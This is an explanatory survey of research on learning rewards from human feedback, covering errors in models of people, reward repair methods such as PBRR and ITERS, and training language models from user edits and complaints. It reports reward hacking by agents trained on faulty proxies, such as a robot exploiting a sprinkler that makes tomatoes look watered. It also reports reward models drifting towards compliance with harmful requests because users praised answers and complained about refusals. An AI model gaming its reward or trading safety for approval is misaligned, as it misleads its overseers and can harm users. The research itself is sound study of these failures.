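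In theory, a tiny error in the learner's model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are best when an unknown reward parameter w is near 0, and high numbers are best when it is near 1. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that w is near 1. But when w is near 0, this person vastly overvalues numbers extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall, and the learner's model of them is almost perfect. Yet w could still be near 0, the opposite of what the learner inferred.

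Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the learned reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a person can exist for whom the squared error in the reward exceeds half of its largest possible value, however small the error in the model. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's departures from the model would have to fall exactly on the actions in the data.

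The error stays bounded if behaviour changes with the reward in a regular way. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must form a single dome as the reward parameters vary, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. When both the real and the assumed behaviour meet this condition,

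average ‖w(learned) − w(true)‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the model's error therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward, which lowers the limit on the reward error by about 29%. A flatter dome has a smaller c, so the guarantee is weaker.

The condition can fail even in simple tasks. In one small navigation problem, moving up is the best choice when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As the parameter varies, the probability of moving up therefore has two peaks. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could infer a very wrong reward without knowing it.

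Their experiments produced no such disasters. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes they are skilled could infer the wrong location for the pad. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

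These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number to learn. The bound also limits the error in the reward, not in the resulting behaviour. The spinning arm's reward model was only slightly wrong about joint speed, but that was enough to ruin the arm's behaviour.

### Mistaking what the user could do for what they wanted

A learner can also be wrong about which options the user had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they noticed. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more. The set of options that a person chooses from is their choice set, and the usual model of the choice is

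P(option chosen) = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the choice set.

An option that is missing from the user's real choice set but present in the assumed one looks like an option the user rejected.

The same thing can happen with corrections. Suppose a seated user wants a robot arm to stay as far from a laptop as possible. The arm's planned clearance is 0.2, and the user can reach only far enough to push it to 0.35 or 0.5. They push it to 0.5. The robot assumes they could also have chosen 0.65 or 0.8. It considers two possible rewards equally likely: one is 10 times the clearance, and the other is highest at 0.5 and falls by 10 for each unit of clearance in either direction. With β = 1, the user's choice has these probabilities:

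| Choice set | If more clearance is always better | If 0.5 is best |
|---|---|---|
| What the user could do (0.2, 0.35, 0.5) | 79% | 79% |
| What the robot assumes (also 0.65, 0.8) | 4% | 65% |

The user corrected the robot as far as they could, but the robot's choice set wrongly includes larger corrections, so it infers that they didn't want to go further. It becomes 94% sure that the user wants a clearance of 0.5. With the right choice set, the same push would leave it undecided between the two rewards.

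A learner that assumes only that the corrected path is better than the original avoids this mistake, because moving from 0.2 to 0.5 is the same improvement under both rewards. This is another advantage of coactive learning, which never treats a correction as the best one available. But it learns less from a user who could have chosen any correction.

Freedman and colleagues tested the problem with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They had the robot assume a choice set that differed from the person's real one, then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch. A wrong choice set often made no difference to the reward, and some mismatches increased it by chance.

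The harm was greatest when the person lacked the best option and had options that the robot didn't consider. Mean regret was 2.06 in that case, compared with 0.23 when the robot considered all the person's options as well as some they didn't have. In one example, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's assumed set was shorter or crossed less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the worst one, and the robot inferred that they liked long routes and lava.

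The researchers suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. That wouldn't help the seated user, whose robot already assumes too many options. The researchers also suggest that robots check their assumed choice set with the person, so this robot could ask whether the user had wanted to push further.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

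All these remedies change the learner, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change how people answer. They consider two main assumptions about how people compare short stretches of behaviour. The usual one is that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. The other is that they prefer the stretch with lower regret, meaning its decisions were closer to the best available.

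A driver can score more points over a few moves while making worse decisions. In the researchers' driving game, each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose two drivers start ten moves from the goal. The first steps back to collect a coin and returns, for a total of −1. The second drives two moves towards the goal, for a total of −2. The second driver has the lower total but made better decisions, because they are now two moves closer to the goal and will finish with 40 points instead of 39. If people judge the decisions but the learner assumes they compare totals, it will undervalue the coin, because the driver people prefer made just as many moves and collected no coin.

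The researchers taught participants the points system and then tried three ways of influencing their comparisons. The first displayed each path's total reward or regret. The second trained people to calculate one of these and use it in their judgements. The third changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about good decision-making. The table shows whether each method moved people's answers towards the intended model, compared with a group that received none of them.

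| Change | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Displaying the number requires already knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Training is more practical but tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret were too fatigued to do so in the new game. People's answers also fitted the regret model fairly well without training, which left less room for improvement.

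Changing the question is easy, but its effect on people's answers is hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which was not the one they were aiming for.

In most cases, the rewards learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the comparison groups. The exception was training people to compare totals in the original game, where their answers fitted the model better but the learned rewards produced worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what can be learned about the reward from totals, so good agreement between people and the model does not guarantee a good result.

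This could distort what the feedback is supposed to measure. The researchers say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. Their experiments can't test whether they succeeded, because the points system fixed what participants were supposed to value. Someone judging a household robot has no points system to consult, and training could change what they care about, especially if they are still working it out.

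No question is entirely neutral. The researchers cite studies in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. Asking which path had the better immediate outcome is legitimate as long as the learner interprets the answer as a judgement about immediate outcomes.

Training people to follow a formula is riskier when the formula leaves something out. If a robot has no feature for the tilt of a cup, people trained to judge only by the robot's existing features may stop objecting to spilled coffee. Their answers would then fit the model well, and the robot would lose the inconsistent feedback that could reveal the missing feature.

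The researchers also suggest asking different questions and learning from each set of answers under its own assumption. For example, people would say that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A learner could use both answers if each were labeled with its question.

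## Can a faulty reward be repaired instead of learned from nothing?

Someone who sets up a robot can usually write down most of what they want, such as quick deliveries, and will probably get part of it wrong. The result is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want that may differ from it. Learning from preferences normally discards the proxy and starts with a blank reward model. A repair method keeps the proxy and learns only what to add to it:

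repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

The correction g assigns a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Adding g to the proxy reward can produce any reward, since g can be whatever the proxy leaves out. Repair saves effort only if g is easier to learn than the whole reward.

### A proxy with two mistakes

Suppose a robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk through a building with 20 sections of corridor. The proxy subtracts one point per minute, and the user agrees with it about 18 of the sections. One of the other two takes a minute and runs through a nursery where a baby is asleep, so the user would subtract 10 points. The other takes two minutes and has a wet floor, so the user would subtract 7. Every route starts and ends with the same two one-minute sections.

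| Route | Reward under the proxy | Reward the user has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Through the nursery | −3 | −12 |
| Over the wet floor | −4 | −9 |
| Long corridor | −6 | −6 |
| Old route | −8 | −8 |

The robot's previous software always took the old route, which is safe but slow. With the proxy, the robot goes through the nursery. The user prefers the old route, so the learner lowers the reward for the nursery section until the nursery route scores below −8. Lowering the reward for a section that both routes share would not change their order. The robot then tries the wet floor, the user again prefers the old route, and the learner lowers the reward for that section too. On the third attempt, the robot takes the long corridor. The user prefers it to the old route, as the proxy predicts, so the learner changes nothing.

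The robot found the best route after two corrections, and neither had to be exact. The correction for the nursery only had to be below −5 and the one for the wet floor below −4, while the true differences are −9 and −5.

A learner without the proxy must estimate 20 rewards. From the same two comparisons, it would learn that the old route is better than the nursery and the wet floor, but nothing about the long corridor. It could fit both answers by giving the old route a high reward, and the robot would then keep taking that route. The user would have to answer more questions about the other sections before the learned rewards led the robot to try them.

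### How the repair works

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turn this idea into a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations, which plays the part of the old route. Each round has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current repaired reward. In the first round g is zero, so this is the proxy.
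2. The program records trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. A person compares trajectories from one policy with trajectories from the other.
4. A neural network learns g again from all the comparisons so far.

The first step exposes mistakes in the proxy reward, because a policy optimized for that reward will reach states where it is too high. The policy's trajectories are compared with those of a reference policy, since comparing only trajectories that exploit the same mistake may never reveal it.

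A comparison that contradicts the proxy doesn't settle what to change. The learner could raise the reward of the trajectory the person preferred or lower the reward of the other one. PBRR favours lowering, because many cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that pays too much for something. It trains g to minimise

preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)².

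Here g(A) is the total correction along trajectory A. The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the repaired reward. The first average covers pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly and discourages corrections to either trajectory. The second covers the remaining pairs and discourages corrections only to the preferred trajectory, so most of the change falls on the rejected one.

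These penalties also affect what the robot tries next. Transitions that nobody has objected to keep their proxy reward, so the policy moves on to the next most promising behaviour instead of copying the reference policy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the comparisons can override the assumption that the proxy reward is too high.

### What the theory guarantees

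Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the repaired policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has zero regret (shortfall from the best available decisions) under that reward, so none of its trajectories has more regret than any of the reference policy's. If the repaired reward agrees with every comparison the person made, and the person judges by true regret, the policy's trajectories also have no more true regret than the reference policy's. The proof requires the policy to have stopped changing because the comparisons involve the previous round's policy.

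These conditions are hard to meet because the person must never make a mistake, the comparisons must cover every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and the learned reward must fit every comparison. Even if they are met, the guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor.

A second result covers a variant that switches to the pair of policies expected to be most informative when comparing the reference policy with the current one would teach the learner too little. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the variant's average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, the same rate as in coactive learning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues confirmed this pattern in three random tasks with six states each. Finding the most informative pair is impractical with neural networks, so their main experiments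 always used the reference policy, and this guarantee doesn't apply to those experiments.

### Tests on four faulty proxies

The researchers used four simulated tasks in which earlier work had found reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of training on it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
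| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | The patient's health suffers | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | 6,241 |

They compared PBRR with three main alternatives and some combinations of them. The first learned a reward from nothing. The second kept the proxy reward unchanged but penalised the policy for deviating from the reference policy, as in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025). The third came from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) and, like PBRR, adds a learned correction to a prior reward. It uses the ordinary preference loss, and in these tests its queries were the pairs of trajectories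 from the current policy whose predicted preference was least certain.

After two rounds, PBRR performed substantially better than every alternative in all the tasks except traffic, where learning from nothing did equally well. Two rounds required 722 comparisons in the tomato task, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. Over nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative at some point in those three tasks, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR in any task after the first round of comparisons. PBRR also beat the reference policy in all four tasks.

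The tomato task shows why the other methods struggled. In the 1,800 comparisons given to the method that learned from nothing, visiting more tomatoes was always better, so it rewarded every step onto a tomato's square. The robot then stayed on one square and kept collecting the reward, although each tomato needs watering only once. The method of Cao and colleagues compared only trajectories that headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. It learned to reward visits to those tomatoes, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. Cao and colleagues had reported good results on robot tasks, probably because their proxies already led the robots towards the goal.

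Both parts of PBRR seem to matter. With the ordinary preference loss, it learned to overvalue the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered and ignored the others. Giving the new loss to the competing repair methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in traffic. The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little, and even a randomly initialised one gave similar results. However, a guarantee of doing no worse than a random policy is weak.

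A program made all the comparisons, using the true reward with some random errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this many expert judgements would be prohibitively expensive. At one minute each, a single round of the pandemic task would take a person more than 100 hours. The totals overstate the work somewhat, because the program compared every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other. The 361 tomato comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, and ranking those would answer all 361.

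### Marking what went wrong and saying why

A comparison of two whole trajectories doesn't show which moment was bad. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method, ITERS, that lets the user mark it. ITERS pauses training at intervals and shows the user the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward. The user selects a stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection by naming a feature, naming the actions, or writing a simple rule.

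The user's explanation lets a program turn one marked stretch of behavior into 10,000 examples. Suppose a user dislikes it when a self-driving car changes lanes more than twice in five steps, and names the car's sideways position as the reason. The program keeps the sideways positions almost the same and randomizes everything else, including the car's speed and the surrounding traffic. If the user names actions instead, the program keeps those actions. If the user writes a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week" for a shop's stock-management system, the program generates random weeks that satisfy the rule.

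A neural network trains on these examples to predict how often the user has marked similar behaviour. Its prediction, multiplied by a strength λ, is added to the original reward as a penalty, so behaviour that the user marks repeatedly is penalised more heavily. PBRR instead has to infer from many comparisons which transitions are at fault.

By filling in unmentioned features at random, ITERS assumes that everything the user didn't mention is irrelevant in all circumstances. This is a stronger assumption than Peng and colleagues made, since they only swapped unmentioned features between the two options a user had seen. The car's examples therefore include lane changes that avoid a collision, and the network learns to penalise those too. The original reward still punishes crashes, so the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the two penalties.

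Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with simulated feedback in three tasks, each with one penalty missing from the reward. At the best setting of λ, agents trained with ITERS came to match agents trained on the true reward. In the driving task, the measure was how often they changed lanes.

| Task | Missing cost | Average number of stretches marked |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal in a grid world | Turning on the spot | 3 |
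| Managing stock | Frequent deliveries | 4.34 |
| Driving on a motorway | Frequent lane changes | 123.33 |

Driving needed far more feedback because a car can weave between lanes in many ways. The right strength also varied. In the grid world, λ = 0.1 worked fastest and 0.2 was slower, perhaps because the heavier penalties discouraged good actions too. Driving needed λ = 2, and a value of 1 was not enough within 50 rounds. The researchers found these values by trial and error, checking the results against the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

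The simulated user also applied one precise rule and gave the matching explanation every time. A real person might mark a stretch of behavior because it felt unsafe but blame the wrong feature, and ITERS would copy that mistake 10,000 times. Someone who can already state the rule, such as "more than five orders in a week", could add the penalty to the reward by hand. ITERS looks most useful for people who can name the relevant feature or action but not the exact rule. The researchers left testing with real users to future work.

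### When repair fails

Repair requires a proxy reward that is at least partly right. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning the reward from nothing in such cases. But PBRR can tolerate a proxy that is quite wrong in places. In another test, the proxy penalized the robot for visiting three of the nine tomatoes, and PBRR recovered, though it needed more comparisons.

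PBRR can also stop at a mediocre policy. Suppose the building with the nursery has one more route, which scores −7 under the proxy but is worth −5 to the user because it passes the post room. The robot takes the long corridor, which scores −6, and the user prefers it to the old route. The proxy already ranks that pair correctly, so PBRR leaves it unchanged and the robot never tries the route past the post room. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. Comparing other pairs of policies could reveal the mistake, but they left that step out of their main experiments.

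Comparisons can't correct a fault that never appears in the trajectories. When the researchers trained new insulin policies on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, performance eventually got worse. The longer training probably led to behaviour that the earlier policies had never tried, so no comparison had covered it. The researchers advise training a new policy for no longer than during the repair.

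A user can see the trajectory and still miss the fault. The sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so a person watching the robot might well prefer the trajectories that exploit it. The simulated user could not be fooled like this because its answers came from the true reward. Careless answers are also a problem. PBRR did worse on the tomato task when the researchers added enough noise that a choice previously right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

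Developers can also repair reward models learned from preferences. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 conference paper, found that five high-quality reward models for language still had biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. Its repair needed few labels and reduced the targeted biases without making the scores worse overall, but it is meant only for simple biases that come from accidental correlations. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit the last part of the network, which produces the score, without retraining. To find the faults, they built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version that exploits one of 13 known weaknesses. All eight reward models they tested failed badly on some of these weaknesses.

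## How are users' edits, replies and choices used to train language models?

Users often correct a language model without meaning to teach it anything. They rewrite a sentence in a drafted email, complain that an answer is too vague, or pick the better of two versions. Developers can collect these corrections cheaply because users make them anyway. But an edit or a complaint can mean several things, just as a push on a robot arm can, so developers have to choose how to interpret it for training.

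### Three ways to read an edit

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) set out the basic problem in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each round, a writing assistant drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits the draft before using it. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version. The aim is to keep the total edit distance low over many rounds.

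In the PRELUDE framework, the assistant tries to put the preference behind a user's edits into words. The CIPHER method does this by asking a language model what would explain each substantial edit. The answer might be "bullet points" or "informal tone". CIPHER stores each answer with a numerical description of the document and adds the stored preferences to the prompt when it encounters a similar document.

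GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 rounds, with hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant with access to the hidden preferences reduced them by 86% and 94%. Learning one preference for all kinds of document increased edits to summaries, presumably because a style that suits notes on a Wikipedia page doesn't suit a news story for children. In a small test, three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the assistant with the preference in its prompt.

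CIPHER changes a memory and leaves the language model as it was. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, use the same kind of edits to train the model itself. They point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of training data:

| Reading of the edit | What the model learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | To write the edited draft | The user may have stopped before the draft was good |
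| Preference | To favour the edited draft over the original | The drafts may not be varied enough to show which changes matter |
| Cost | To write drafts that need few changes | The cost may be hard to predict from the draft |

For the preference reading, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but defines the reward of an answer through the language model's own probabilities:

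implied reward = constant × log(probability of the answer now / probability before training).

Training raises the implied reward of the edited draft relative to the original, so the language model acts as its own reward model. Treating the amount of editing as a penalty would instead use an explicit reward model, trained to predict how much a user will change. Edit distance is a crude measure of this penalty because correcting a wrong date may change one word and adjusting the tone may change fifty, though the date may matter more.

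### When is it safe to imitate an edit?

The theory of Misra and colleagues begins with an assumption about how people edit. For any two drafts A and B of the same text,

P(user changes A into B) / P(user changes B into A) = P\*(B) / P\*(A).

Here P\* is the probability that an ideal model would write the draft, where an ideal model keeps expected edits low while staying close to the starting model. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write B as A, users change A into B four times as often as they change B into A. Misra and colleagues show that the pairs of original and edited drafts then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with less expected editing counting as a higher reward. This justifies using DPO, even though the user wrote one of the two drafts.

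They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it directly into the best possible text. Imitating the edits then moves the model towards the ideal one, but up to 1 − γ of the original distance between the two models' probabilities may remain, however many edits the developer collects. If γ is 0.8, up to 20% of the distance may remain, and if γ is 0.1, up to 90% may. For a long email with many good versions, γ may be very small.

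Preference learning has no such floor, because the edited draft only has to be better than the original. But it needs drafts varied enough to separate good policies from bad ones, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many edits. Learning from the cost needs the fewest edits when a simple function can predict the cost and the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing what the ideal model would.

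To test these predictions, the researchers had a language model, Qwen 3 32B, play two kinds of user with a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief", "second person" and "show emotions". The same ideal text would have satisfied both users. The strong user applied the whole list in every edit, while the weak user applied a random selection each time, so a single edit by the weak user rarely produced that text.

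The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of these four datasets and tested the trained models over 200 rounds with the strong user. The table shows the average number of word changes per word of the draft, so lower is better. They did not test the cost reading, which was difficult to implement.

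| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edits (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Do both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

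As the theory predicts, imitation nearly halved the edits to summaries when the model learned from the strong user, and hardly helped when it learned from the weak one. DPO's results depended less on the kind of user, but with the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training at all. Its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before measuring the edits. In Jain and colleagues' robot experiments, treating corrections as improvements had been clearly better than treating them as ideal, but for language models neither approach was reliably better by itself.

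The last method in the table uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best. It chooses among three models, one trained by each of the methods in the rows above it. After trying each once, it subtracts a bonus from each model's average cost so far, with a larger bonus for models it has tried less often, and picks the model with the lowest result. This lets it adapt to a user who differs from the ones in the training data, but it wastes some rounds on the worse models. It was never the best method. In its worst case it fell 0.159 short of the best method, a negligible advantage over training on both readings at once, which fell 0.161 short in its own worst case. The ranking stayed the same when a different language model played the user during the test.

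### What follow-up messages contain

Chatbot users more often reply to an answer than edit it. Much of the research on their replies uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations that people let researchers record in return for free access to ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages. In 26.5% of all user messages, the user tried again and gave feedback, for example by asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users tried again with feedback in 83% of their messages, probably because satisfied people had already ended their conversations.

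These shares depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Excluding opening messages, 36% of the replies in this count contained feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to sort 10,000 replies from the same collection and found negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. A user who rewords a request may be complaining about the answer or correcting a request they noticed was unclear.

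Praise can be misleading as well as rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users were praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would teach it to answer such requests more often.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on users' complaints. For each request whose answer had drawn a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one based on the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the other on the request alone. They then trained smaller models on one set of answers or the other. With WildChat data, training Vicuna-7B on the answers informed by complaints, rather than on those based on the request alone, raised its score on a benchmark of 80 short questions from 6.4 to 6.9.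 On a benchmark of longer and more complex requests, it lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral-7B's from 51.7 to 31.8.

The researchers suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model less faithful to clear requests. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in reply to the first message will also give it to people who wanted cheese.

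### Rewriting an answer in light of a complaint

Jin and colleagues try to avoid this by telling the model about the person. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), begins by having a language model condense each user's past conversations into a short description called a persona. The persona might mention that the user likes statistics and dislikes long introductions. One version of RLHI then works as follows:

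1. A program finds a message in which the user complains or asks for a change.
2. The language model rewrites its previous answer to deal with the complaint.
3. A filter discards rewrites that a reward model scores below the original answer, along with other pairs of low quality.
4. DPO trains the language model to prefer the rewrite, with the persona included in the prompt.

Because the prompt includes the persona, the model can learn to give vegan recipes only to users whose history suggests they want them.

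The other version of RLHI covers requests that drew no complaint. The language model generates 64 answers, and an existing reward model scores them using the user's persona and the conversation. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO. The user's history affects these scores only by changing the reward model's input.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on the last five conversations from each of 100 users, which they had held back from training. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new answer won.

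| Training | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the overall improvement came from further training that didn't use complaints or personas to judge answers. Using the complaint added 5.7 points, and giving the reward model the persona added 3.4. The persona helped most with how well answers fitted the user, adding 8.3 points on that measure. But o3 judged fit by summarising the user's history, much as the training method did, which may favour the method. Ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the model without the further training in 73% and 74% of comparisons. Their judgements support the training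 as a whole but don't show what the complaints contributed.

Complaints can help train a model even when they don't say how to fix the problem. In a separate test, the researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems and simulated a user who only pointed to the faulty step. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, two of which were not about mathematics, from 26.5% to 31.8%.

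In the main experiment, the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers. To avoid training on those answers, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit them. One weakness is that some complaints may describe a fault that the new answer doesn't have.

### Is the feedback noisy, or is the judge missing the point?

In RLHI, training on rewrites raised the overall win rate by more than 20 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict the user's earlier requests.

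Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that part of the problem is how researchers measure improvement. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two language models revise the answers that users had complained about, with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the complaint 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%.

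They then selected the cases in which only the revision informed by the complaint had solved the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. It chose the one that solved the problem in 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen, and otherwise chose the other revision or called a tie. Revisions made without the complaint tended to improve style more than content, which seems to have affected its choices.

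A plausible explanation is that a model that can't find a mistake by itself also has trouble recognising when someone has fixed it. The researchers tested this by planting errors in good answers. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. Complaints would then be most valuable when an automatic judge is least able to confirm their value. A filter like the one in RLHI, which relies on a reward model to recognise improvements, may discard some of the best feedback.

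The evidence from real conversations is rough because another language model judged whether each revision had solved the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators. Agreement was strong for the planted errors, and feedback helped there too. In a sample of planted errors, Qwen fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong (which is all a thumbs-down conveys), 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

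Feedback can also be clear but apply only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to judge which real complaints would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it found that only 47.9% would. The rest included requests like the vegan recipe. Such requests are the most useful kind of feedback for a model that serves one person, though they are noise when training a model for everyone.

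### Turning replies into grades

RLHI rewrites an answer only when a user explicitly complains, and it uses a reward model trained elsewhere. Peng and colleagues instead train a new reward model on users' replies, so that it can score answers to requests no user has made yet. They have a language model sort the replies into five levels of satisfaction. The example replies below are invented.

| Level | Example reply | Grade of the previous answer |
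|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "The second date is wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Now write me a poem." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Why does the second method work?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you." | 4 |

This produced about 186,000 graded answers. For each answer, the reward model learns to estimate three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

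score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. These scores are on a common scale, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model, which have meaning only as differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer could therefore set one minimum score for answers to all kinds of requests. On held-out conversations, the new reward model was better than conventional ones at separating answers users accepted from those they rejected.

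Some grades rest on generous assumptions. A related question counts as approval, though people also ask questions when an answer confuses them. To get more positive examples, the researchers regraded as positive about 12,000 neutral replies that came within two turns of a positive reply on a similar topic. They had checked this idea on 20 examples, 18 of which supported it. Treating approval as quality has other risks too, as OpenAI learned from a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

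User feedback is noisy partly because users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model that learns from those complaints will favour compliance. The researchers used a language model to find and correct 572 misleading labels of this kind, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model preferred the refusal of a harmful request in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

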